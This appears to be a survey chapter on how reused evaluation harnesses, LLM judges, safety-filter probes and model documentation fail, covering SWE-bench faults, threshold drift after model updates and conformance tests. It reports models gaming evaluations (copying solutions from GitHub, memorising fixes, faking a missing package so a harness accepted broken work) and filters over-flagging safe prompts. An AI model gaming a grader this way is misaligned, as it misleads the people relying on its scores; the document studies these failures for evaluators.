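A common harness also passes its mistakes on to everyone who uses it. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real faults in twelve open-source projects, and a model's fix must pass hidden tests from the project's original repair. OpenAI and a group of engineers selected the 500 tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates. Three engineers reviewed each candidate for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

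They still missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

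About a third of the audited tasks had tests that passed only if the fix was written in one specific way. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so a model could write a correct fix and still fail because it used a different name.

A model that had memorized the original repair would have the right name, and OpenAI found signs of such memorization in every leading model it tested. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included details from the release notes of the software it was repairing. A higher score on such tasks may reflect better memorization of the answers instead of better programming.

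OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken too. Among the suspicious cases, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and engineers judged 249 to be broken. One person's separate audit, reported on the LessWrong page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

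A broken task can be too easy as well as too hard, since some tests accept incomplete fixes. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Together these make up 66% of the tasks, but this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because many of the repairs only changed grading files. In one repaired task, the hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to answer "Sample.app". No model had solved the task until an engineer added a sentence about removing the ending, after which all five systems the researchers tried could solve it. The researchers accepted each rewritten instruction only after a second engineer had solved the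 task from the text alone.

They also found that the old harness could accept solutions that did not work, because it graded each fix on the machine the model had just used. Some models could not download a software package they needed, so they made a fake one, which the harness accepted. The new harness copies only the fix to a clean machine. It also blocks internet access, after an earlier check in which a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. As with Irregular's simulated networks, an open connection had changed what the test measured.

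Most of these faults come from reusing tests for a new purpose. Developers write tests to check their own fix, so those tests can safely depend on a name the developers have just chosen. Using the same tests to judge other people's fixes assumes that any correct fix would pass. The faults became easier to see as models improved, because an unfair test makes little difference to a model that can't solve the task anyway.

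### Models that grade other models

Hidden tests can't grade an essay, and they are awkward for short factual answers with many possible phrasings. Many harnesses therefore use a second language model as a judge. In SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, a model extracts and grades each answer, and Epoch says that the choice of grading model can have a sizable effect on scores.

This kind of reuse is safest when the judge shares few mistakes with the models it grades. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge that is also right on 80 accepts only answers that match its own. The judge gives the same wrong answer as the first model on 12 questions and the same wrong answer as the second on 4. It gives the first model 84 points, because it accepts the 12 shared mistakes and rejects 8 correct answers. It gives the second model 68, because it accepts 4 mistakes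 and rejects 16 correct answers. The first model scores 16 points higher than an equally accurate model because it shares more of the judge's mistakes.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of this overlap called CAPA. It has the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. For two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, the result is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their final choices. The correction matters because two very accurate models will agree on most questions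 even if their mistakes are independent.

Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, this was 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had similar errors even across companies. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore help less than hoped.

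Faulty questions can exaggerate how much models' errors overlap. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. Some wrong options are also plausible enough that models with little else in common choose them. Both effects make it harder to say why errors overlap, but the evaluator still gets a wrong score if the judge accepts the same wrong answer as the model being tested.

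An evaluator can look for this bias by having people grade a sample of each model's answers and comparing their grades with the judge's. The comparison should be made separately for each model, because the average can hide the bias. In the example above, the judge's average score for the two models is 76%, only 4 points below their true average accuracy, but its score is 4 points too high for one model and 12 points too low for the other.

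## Experiments that keep a safety filter and change its surroundings

A safety filter can start making different decisions even if its weights and threshold stay the same. A company may replace the model whose activations the filter reads, use the filter on content from another domain, or receive a different mix of harmful and harmless items. Researchers have tested all three changes.

### Setting a threshold

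Developers often set a filter's threshold by first choosing the share of harmless items they are willing to flag, such as 1%. They then score harmless items that were not in the filter's training data and choose the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of them. With 1,000 items, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score.

Ten scores are not many to rely on. If a developer repeated the procedure with other random sets of 1,000 items, the true false-positive rate would usually fall between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 items, the range would be about 0.7% to 1.3%.

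Keeping the same threshold also relies on harmless items continuing to get similar scores. Suppose their scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update to the underlying model then changes every score *s* to 0.5 + 1.2*s*, the filter will flag any item whose old score was at least (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.525. About 6.4% of harmless items scored that high. On a site with a million harmless items a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to 64,000 a day.

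The AUROC would not change, because the formula keeps all the items in the same order. The shift of 0.5 alone would raise the false-positive rate to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone would raise it to 2.6%.

The filter would also catch more harmful items. If the harmful items' old scores had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the share it flags would rise from about 75% to 93%. An update that turned *s* into 0.8*s* − 0.5 would instead cut false alarms to about 0.02% and detection to 30%. The AUROC would be 0.983 before and after either update.

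The normal curve is a simplification that is often least accurate at the extremes, where developers put their thresholds. Real updates also move some items more than others, so the ranking changes a little.

### Replacing the model under a probe

A probe is especially vulnerable to this problem because it takes another model's activations as input. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version and kept the same probes and thresholds.

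The experiment covered 16 updates to open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers tested two of the updates on two collections of prompts and the rest on one, which made 18 cases. In each case they trained five versions of the probe. They also randomly split the harmless prompts 1,000 times, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it, so that the results would not depend on a single split.

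A filter counted as too strict if its false-positive rate at least doubled and too lax if the rate fell by half or more. Ten of the 18 filters became too strict, one became too lax, and seven stayed between those limits. If several products shared one of the affected probes and its model, an update would change all their filters at once.

The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case, and it changed by no more than that in any other. The table shows six of the 18 cases.

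| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | × 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, both chat | × 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
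| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The multipliers are averages over the 1,000 divisions, so Mistral's is 17.4 and not 15.12/1.01, or about 15. The first four rows and the last two also use different collections of prompts.)

The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 more than tripled the filter's false-positive rate, although the AUROC was the same to three decimal places. In all ten cases where the filter became too strict, it also caught more harmful prompts. A company that tested the filter only on harmful prompts would therefore think the update had improved it.

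The second Mistral update is more worrying because the share of harmful prompts the filter caught fell from about three-quarters to about a third. False alarms almost disappeared, so the company would probably receive fewer complaints.

With looser thresholds, set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the share flagged changed less in relative terms. Five filters became too strict and one too lax. The worked example follows the same pattern, as a 5% threshold would flag 17% after the update, 3.4 times the original rate instead of 6.4 times. But a looser threshold is not necessarily safer, since the 5% threshold flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts after the first Mistral update.

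An average can also hide changes for particular kinds of prompt. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. After the Phi update, the probe flagged these prompts 2.2 times as often as before, although its false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%.

#### Fine-tuning for safety

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B themselves, once on Alpaca's everyday instructions and once on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset. They compared the false-positive rate with its target at each layer they examined. After 25 training steps, the rate was typically off by a factor of about 1.6 with Alpaca and about 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF. Longer training did not make the error worse.

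So training a model to be safer may disrupt its filter more than general training does. The researchers suggest, as an interpretation, that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on Alpaca, among other datasets, weakened refusals, so a small effect on a probe doesn't show that fine-tuning has left the model's own behaviour unchanged.

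#### A check without new labels

A company can check for this problem if it has kept the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold. It runs them through the updated model and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their new scores. It then uses a normal curve, as in the worked example, to estimate the false-positive rate before and after the update. Shire and Kim raise an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or at least halved. In the worked example it rises by a factor of 6.4, which would trigger the alarm.

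They compared this with three other checks on 156 combinations of update, prompt collection and network layer. The AUROC check, which they adapted from a benchmark by Duan, raises an alarm if the AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70.

| Check | Damaged filters flagged | Undamaged filters cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from the mean and spread of harmless scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
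| Count of harmless prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC check missed nearly all the damage. The general test detected nearly all of it but also flagged almost half of the undamaged filters, because scores can change even when few prompts cross the threshold.

Counting the prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate. With 1,000 prompts, a doubling is a rise from about 10 flagged prompts to about 20, so a few prompts can change the result. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but depends on their fitting a normal curve. It did worst on Qwen2.5, where it flagged only about one in three of the damaged layers.

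The change in mean and spread explains most of the new false-positive rates. Before they had any test scores for nine of the updates, the researchers predicted that it would account for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of 63 combinations of update and layer. It did so in 90.5%, compared with 73.0% for the change in mean alone. But many of the rates had hardly moved, which made them easy to explain. Among the 22 that had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the figures were 77.3% for mean and spread together and 40.9% for the mean alone.

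#### Setting the threshold again

To repair the filter, the company scores the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and chooses a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the worked example, the new threshold would be 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.33, or about 3.30, and the filter would make the same decisions as before the update.

Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine cases from their first group of updates. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, and the probe did not need retraining.

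The new threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. After the first Mistral update, the probe caught 79.1% of harmful prompts with the old threshold, up from 39.6% before the update. With the new threshold it caught 35.1%, slightly worse than before the update. The apparent gain had come from flagging more prompts of all kinds, including harmless ones. In most of the other cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

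This repair requires the text of the prompts, because their old scores can't be used to predict how the new model will treat them. The prompts also have to resemble those for which the company set its target. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous paper, then under review, which found that using harmless prompts from a different population left the rate off target.

#### How far the results reach

The updates fall into two groups. In the first, the filter became too strict in eight of nine cases. In the second, it became too strict in two of nine and too lax in one. Most updates in the first group replaced a base model with a chat model, and both models received plain text. Most in the second replaced one chat model with another and used each model's chat template, with a different selection of prompts. Any of these differences could explain why the filter went wrong more often in the first group.

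The kind of update may matter. In the anonymous paper's tests of two other models at different stages of training, thresholds moved less when an update started from a model that had already had chat training.

In the second group, both of the updates that made the filter too strict also changed the text around the user's message, for instance by adding a default system prompt, so the new weights may not be the only cause. The results also depended on which activations the probe used. When Shire and Kim used those at the end of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, no update in the second group made the filter too strict, and two more made it too lax.

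The researchers did not predict many of the main results. They chose the limits of double and half after seeing the first scores, and sorted the 18 cases after seeing all the scores. Four of the ten filters they classed as too strict were close enough to the upper limit that dividing the prompts differently could have put them on the other side of it. This matters little for the Mistral results, which are far outside the limits, but the count of 11 damaged filters out of 18 is not a good estimate of how often updates damage filters. The researchers also did not claim that any company had left a probe and threshold unchanged through such an update.

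#### Studies that judge probes by AUROC

Other researchers have used AUROC to decide whether a probe still works after an update, with mixed results. According to Shire and Kim, Duan found that fine-tuning with adapters typically lowered a probe's AUROC by about 0.037. Bakker and Louizos found average losses of 0.051 to 0.097. In Shire and Kim's fine-tuning runs, the typical loss was only about 0.009. The three studies used different models, prompts and training data, and it is not known why their results differ.

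Tsatsos was more optimistic, judging that probes trained on a base model could be reused on chat and distilled models derived from it. But even in that study, probes at their default threshold more often flagged safe prompts that sound harmful when applied to the distilled models.

If an update shifts all of the filter's scores, setting a new threshold may be enough to correct the filter. A loss of AUROC is a different fault, because the update has mixed the scores of harmful and harmless prompts and no new threshold can separate them again.

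Judging a repair by AUROC can also be misleading. Duan converted the new model's activations to approximate the old model's, and this recovered enough AUROC to count as a success in all 111 relevant cases. Shire and Kim tried two versions of the same idea without changing the threshold. One left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests, and the other did so in 13. Both versions met the AUROC standard in every test, as the unrepaired probes had.

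### Moving a filter to another domain

An experiment can also change the content a filter screens while keeping the model and threshold the same. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters on eight domains, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. They used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules from more than 150 published policies. Other language models then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with safe examples on the same topics. The table shows the share of harmful examples that five of the filters caught in six parts of the test.

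| Filter | Private messages | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 81.6% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| LLM Guard (uses GPT-4o) | 78.1% | 75.6% | 55.7% | 33.1% | 90.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 54.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 29.0% | 75.9% | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 49.4% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 7.5% | 69.8% | 38.7% |
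| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

Some of this variation reflects the difficulty of the domain. No filter caught more than 56.1% of the harmful examples about code, so a low score there doesn't show that a filter is specialised for other domains. Changes in the filters' ranking between domains are better evidence of specialisation. Llama Guard 4 caught more of the legal examples than LLM Guard did, but almost none of the examples based on the EU AI Act, where LLM Guard caught more than half.

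A newer version of a filter can do better in one domain and worse in another. From Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4, the share of unsafe content caught rose from 7.5% to 29.0% for code but fell from 38.7% to 3.8% for the EU AI Act. Kang and colleagues found that the Llama Guard family improved greatly on Instagram's rules on average over four versions, but the fourth was slightly worse than the third at detecting hate speech.

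Some of the lowest-scoring filters may have done badly because they were built for a different purpose. A general content filter may never have been meant to catch insider trading. Like the word list that Google borrowed to clean C4, it could be adequate for its original job but a poor choice for a new one, such as use at a bank.

Kang and colleagues do not include false-positive rates by domain in their main results, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They give each filter's F1 score, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flagged items that are harmful and *R* is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. For private messages, WildGuard, a filter from the Allen Institute, has an F1 of 0.760 and an *R* of 0.851, which gives a *P* of about 0.69. About half of the examples were harmless, so WildGuard must have flagged nearly 40% of those. The same calculation gives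 a false-positive rate of about 1% for finance.

The first figure may be too high, because the published scores seem to be averages over several kinds of risk. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the same setting can produce very different numbers of false alarms in different domains. The harmless examples were also deliberately difficult, so ordinary messages would probably cause fewer false alarms.

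*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) reports similarly uneven coverage for three newer filters. On average across 13 public datasets, the filters were right 58%, 68% and 69% of the time and missed about half of the harmful items. Many of those datasets contain attempts to manipulate a model with hidden instructions, which some of the filters may not have learned to recognise.

Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft point out that companies often cannot measure the problem by labelling a sample of their own traffic, because privacy rules and contracts forbid staff to read what users write. Some arrangements also forbid another model to read it. A company can then see what its filter decided but not whether the decision was right.

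#### A filter that transferred well

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, had much better results with PolicyGuard-4B, a filter for web agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on websites). The filter reads a written policy and a list of the agent's actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and decides whether the agent broke the policy. One policy forbids submitting a form without completing the mandatory fields.

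The researchers had data from five domains: a forum, a map service, a site for software projects, a shop and the shop's administration pages. They trained the filter on four domains and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each domain had been left out once. Accuracy averaged 93.3% on new examples from the domains used in training and 90.8% on the domain left out. The drop ranged from 1.9 points for the shop to 3.4 for the map service. The average error rate rose from 6.7% to 9.2%, an increase of a little over a third.

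PolicyGuard-4B most likely did better because it receives the policy along with the actions, so in a new domain it can compare the actions with the written rule. A filter that learned a fixed idea of harm in training is not given the text of a new rule, such as one about legal filings.

The domains were also more alike. The researchers used the same format for every action, GPT-4o drafted the policies for all five domains, and another language model labelled most of the examples. Wen and colleagues argue that the small drop shows the filter did not depend on quirks of the data. The small drop is good evidence that the filter did not depend on quirks of a single domain, but any habits of the labelling model would be present in all five, and a filter that had learned them would do well in each. When people relabelled 287 examples, they agreed with the original labels only 89.8% of the time,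 so the filter may have matched the labelling model more closely than people did.

Their paper also reports a result much closer to Poly-Guard's. On the same web-agent task, none of the several ready-made safety filters they tested did better than a filter that never raised an alarm, which would be right about 58% of the time. Llama Guard 3, which flagged nearly everything, was right 42.5% of the time, and Llama Guard 2, which flagged almost nothing, was right 57.5% of the time.

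The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. A filter trained for a task worked fairly well on a similar website, while filters trained for one idea of harm often failed on another. Researchers could separate the effect of the written policy from that of similar data by giving the filters in Poly-Guard the relevant rule with each example and measuring how much of the gap disappears.

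### Changing the mix of traffic

The mix of harmful and harmless items affects how much a company can trust an alarm, even if the filter treats each kind exactly as before. For example, if a filter catches 80% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones, a larger share of its alarms will be false when harmful items are rarer.

| Share of traffic that is harmful | Share of flagged items that are harmful |
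|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 89.9% |
| 1% | 44.7% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% |

Test sets often contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones, as Poly-Guard does. If a filter scored 98.8% on such a test, more than nine in ten of its alarms would still be false on a site where one item in 1,000 is harmful. A team that saw the test score might decide to use the filter to block accounts automatically.

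A change in the share of harmful traffic can also undermine an attempt to correct the threshold. A company without stored harmless prompts might choose a new threshold that flags the same share of its live traffic as before. Shire and Kim found that this worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts took up most of the share that could be flagged, which raised the threshold. On one of their two prompt collections, the filter then caught only 20.5% to 22.9% of harmful prompts.

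#### Reweighting the test examples

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested a way to correct for a new mix. Their main experiment used a gate for a virtual assistant rather than a harm filter. The gate predicts what a user wants and acts only if the prediction seems reliable. Its threshold is meant to ensure that at least 90% of accepted predictions are correct. Some requests are out of scope, meaning that they match nothing the assistant can do, so accepting one is always a mistake.

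Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the original collection. When the researchers raised their share to 30% and kept the old thresholds, only 75.3% of the accepted predictions were correct.

Reweighting changes how much each old labelled example counts so that the set matches the new mix. If the out-of-scope share rises from 6.25% to 30%, each out-of-scope example counts 30/6.25 = 4.8 times and each of the others counts 70/93.75, or about 0.75 times. This gives mistakes on out-of-scope requests more weight, so the company has to choose a stricter threshold.

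With the exact proportions, reweighting raised the share of correct predictions to 93.5%, but the gate accepted only 45.5% of requests. In practice, a company would have to estimate the new proportions. When the researchers estimated them, the gate accepted 68.7% of requests but was right on only 86.7% of them, below the target.

Reweighting also assumes that each kind of request is as hard to judge as before. That assumption fails if the requests look the same but the right answers have changed, as might happen to a harm filter when a harmless phrase becomes a slur. Reweighting can't correct for this because the inputs are the same. Priye and colleagues imitated such a change by turning some confident correct predictions into errors. When they changed 5% of the predictions, fresh labels brought the gate back to 91.3% correct, though it accepted only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, the gate could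 no longer meet the target and accepted nothing.

Smaller changes were hard to notice. The researchers simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and looked for signs of trouble. When 2.5% of the predictions had changed, the monitor raised an alarm within its first 2,000 labels only 11.3% of the time.

The number of labels a company needs depends on how close its filter's error rate is to the limit it wants to guarantee. Suppose it wants to show that no more than 10% of the decisions its filter accepts are wrong, and the true rate is 5%. Priye and colleagues calculate that it needs 179 labelled decisions for an 80% chance of showing this. If it wants a separate guarantee for each of 50 categories, it needs 450 per category, or 13,407 per category if the true rate is 9%.

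## Evidence on documentation, conformance tests and revalidation

Under most proposals for preventing lost assumptions, producers would document more or someone would retest the component. Researchers have measured how often people follow the advice on documentation, but rarely whether following it prevents failures.

### Model cards

A model card is free text, so it can record all five kinds of assumption: inputs, format, settings, purpose and environment. A producer can write that a filter was trained on photographs, that its threshold is meant for softmax scores, and that nobody should use it to close accounts. The card helps only if the next user finds the relevant statement and acts on it.

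Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found model cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022, or 42.8% (the paper's text gives 44.2%, which does not match its counts). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which standard sections each card filled in.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
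|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A training section is more useful for repeating the training than for learning where the model will fail. It can still include a condition the user needs to know, such as that the developers converted all text to lower case. Even when developers filled in the other sections, they often left out such conditions. Only 8.1% of the "Uses" sections described unsuitable uses, and evaluation sections tended to give one average for the whole test set, which can hide failures on a particular group.

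Liang and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers measured how weekly downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and compared this with the change for 92 similar models. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group.

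The two batches together are weak evidence that model cards increase downloads. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, and downloads of the comparison models were counted over the same holiday.

An increase in downloads would not show that model cards make reuse more reliable. A good card might reduce downloads by helping people see that the model does not suit them, while downloads might rise because a persuasive card attracts people who then use the model badly. A better experiment would give developers the same model with or without a card and count how many in each group used the wrong template or threshold.

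Later audits found that almost all popular models now have model cards, but the cards remain uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. About 75% had fields on safety, but many safety statements were too vague to test. For example, a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" does not specify which attacks the producer tried or when the model failed.

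Within those 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a card contained, and the developer's identity mattered more. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to governance documentation when choosing between two well-known models. This is consistent with the findings of Liang and colleagues, who compared the most popular models with all the others.

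Chae and colleagues also report that Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' cards and licences do not refer to it. The policy's restrictions on what the models may be used for are therefore tacit despite being published, and someone who reads everything on a Qwen model's page could still miss them.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, compared with 15.4% in the 2022 data. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so the increase is not good evidence that documentation has improved. More than 80% of the cards had nothing on interpretability, or how people could understand the model's decisions.

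### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's parts, which lets a company search all its products for a faulty part. An AI bill of materials adds items such as datasets, licences, limitations and the base model. It is best suited to conditions that fit in a short field. A program could compare the listed tokenizer with the one a developer has loaded and stop if they differ, but it could do little with a paragraph about the model's purpose.

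Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every bill of materials earned the 20 points for required fields, such as the format's name and a serial number, which any valid file contains. On average, they contained only 19.5% of the fields about the model's training, limits and use.

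Among the fields most relevant to lost assumptions, the lists included the tokenizer type for 61.7% of models, datasets for 39.4% and technical limitations for 16.7%. Nearly all models had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

None of the lists contained an intended use or an evaluation metric. This can't accurately reflect the model cards, since even the 2022 audit found thousands with evaluation sections. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. If so, converting a card into a machine-readable list can lose an assumption that the producer had written down.

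The scores are also a poor measure of how much a user would learn. Many of the 269 models with the highest score were third-party compressed copies of well-known models. As in the hypothetical chain of appliance models, a copy's page can have many completed fields without recording how the copy's maker changed the model.

The lists are also not yet widely used, according to Ajibode and colleagues. Their survey suggests one reason is that producers, who would have to supply the information, most wanted tools that make releases easier, while downstream users wanted better documentation and clearer dependencies.

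### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to supply documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and must include at least the items listed in Annex XII.

| Sort of assumption | What Annex XII requires |
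|---|---|
| Inputs | Kind and maximum size of input; type, origin and curation of the training data, where applicable |
| Format | Format of inputs and outputs |
| Settings | Instructions for use, without naming any setting |
| Purpose | Intended tasks, suitable kinds of system, acceptable-use policy |
| Environment | Relevant software versions, infrastructure and tools; interaction with outside hardware or software |

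A prompt template would probably count as an instruction for use, but the annex does not mention templates, temperatures or thresholds. A provider could complete every item and still leave out the setting its test scores depended on.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The EU AI Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to fine providers from 2 August 2026 and gave providers of models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

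Many of the components in the studies above fall outside this duty. The Act exempts models with a free and open-source licence if their weights, architecture and instructions are public, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A small image classifier like Falconsai's is not a general-purpose model, and an evaluation harness is not a model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider, but under the Commission's 2025 guidelines this generally happens only if the company uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

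It is hard to tell whether the duty has helped. Providers may send the documents privately, so an audit of public pages would miss them. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that the audits of documentation and licensing it reviews, including the one by Liang and colleagues, predate the obligations. It identifies no earlier study that looked broadly at how people on Hugging Face discuss or act on the law.

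### Tests that come with the component

A producer can also release a conformance test, which checks whether a component still behaves as it should in someone else's system. Such a test can reveal a wrong format, setting or environment even if the user has never read about the requirement. It is less useful for checking whether the component suits the user's inputs and purpose, because the producer chooses the test inputs without knowing what the user's customers will ask.

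Moonshot AI released the K2 Vendor Verifier because its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently at different hosts, as it explains in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The test focuses on tool calls, in which a model uses other software, for example to run a search. It sends the host 4,000 requests and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service, and whether each call has the structure the tool requires.

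According to Moonshot AI, an independent evaluation by Andon Labs also found that Moonshot's own service did much better on tool calls.

#### What one failed test uncovered

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how the test exposed several tacit assumptions. vLLM is a program that many hosts use to run open models. One of its contributors ran Kimi K2 on it and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service.

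The main cause was a missing argument to the prompt template, which adds the markers for the start of the model's reply when it receives that argument. Moonshot's code accepted the argument without declaring it by name, and vLLM passes on only declared arguments as a security measure. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.

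A second fault appeared when an earlier message had no text. vLLM converted the empty message into a list, and the template, which expected plain text, inserted the list into the prompt as code.

The third fault was in the labels that identify earlier tool calls. Kimi K2 requires these labels in a particular form, and it may copy the wrong form if one appears in the conversation. Moonshot's service renames the labels before passing them to the model, but the contributor's setup did not, and vLLM discarded calls whose labels it could not parse.

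After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. (The post gives both 971 and 1,007, perhaps from different runs.) In the run with 1,007 valid calls, another 318 were invalid, some because they were for tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with an "Enforcer", which lets the model name only the available tools.

Moonshot's score of no invalid calls therefore depended on the renaming step and the Enforcer as well as the model, and neither of those two came with the weights. This is good evidence that a conformance test can find hidden conditions and lead people to fix them, though it covers only one model and one serving program.

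#### The wider test and its limits

Moonshot later released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the low scores users had reported to wrong sampling settings. The new test first checks that the host enforces the correct settings. It then covers images, long answers, tool calls and programming, although Moonshot has not released the programming part. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models, so they can find faults before their customers do.

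Moonshot sells access to Kimi and uses its own service as the standard, so it benefits when other hosts look worse. A host could also differ from the standard without giving worse answers. Even Moonshot's own two services differed, making 1,286 and 1,301 tool calls, so small differences between hosts mean little.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that a dishonest host could cheat on a public test by recognising the published questions, sending them to the right model and sending all other requests to a cheaper one. Keeping the questions secret only delays this, because the host sees them when they arrive.

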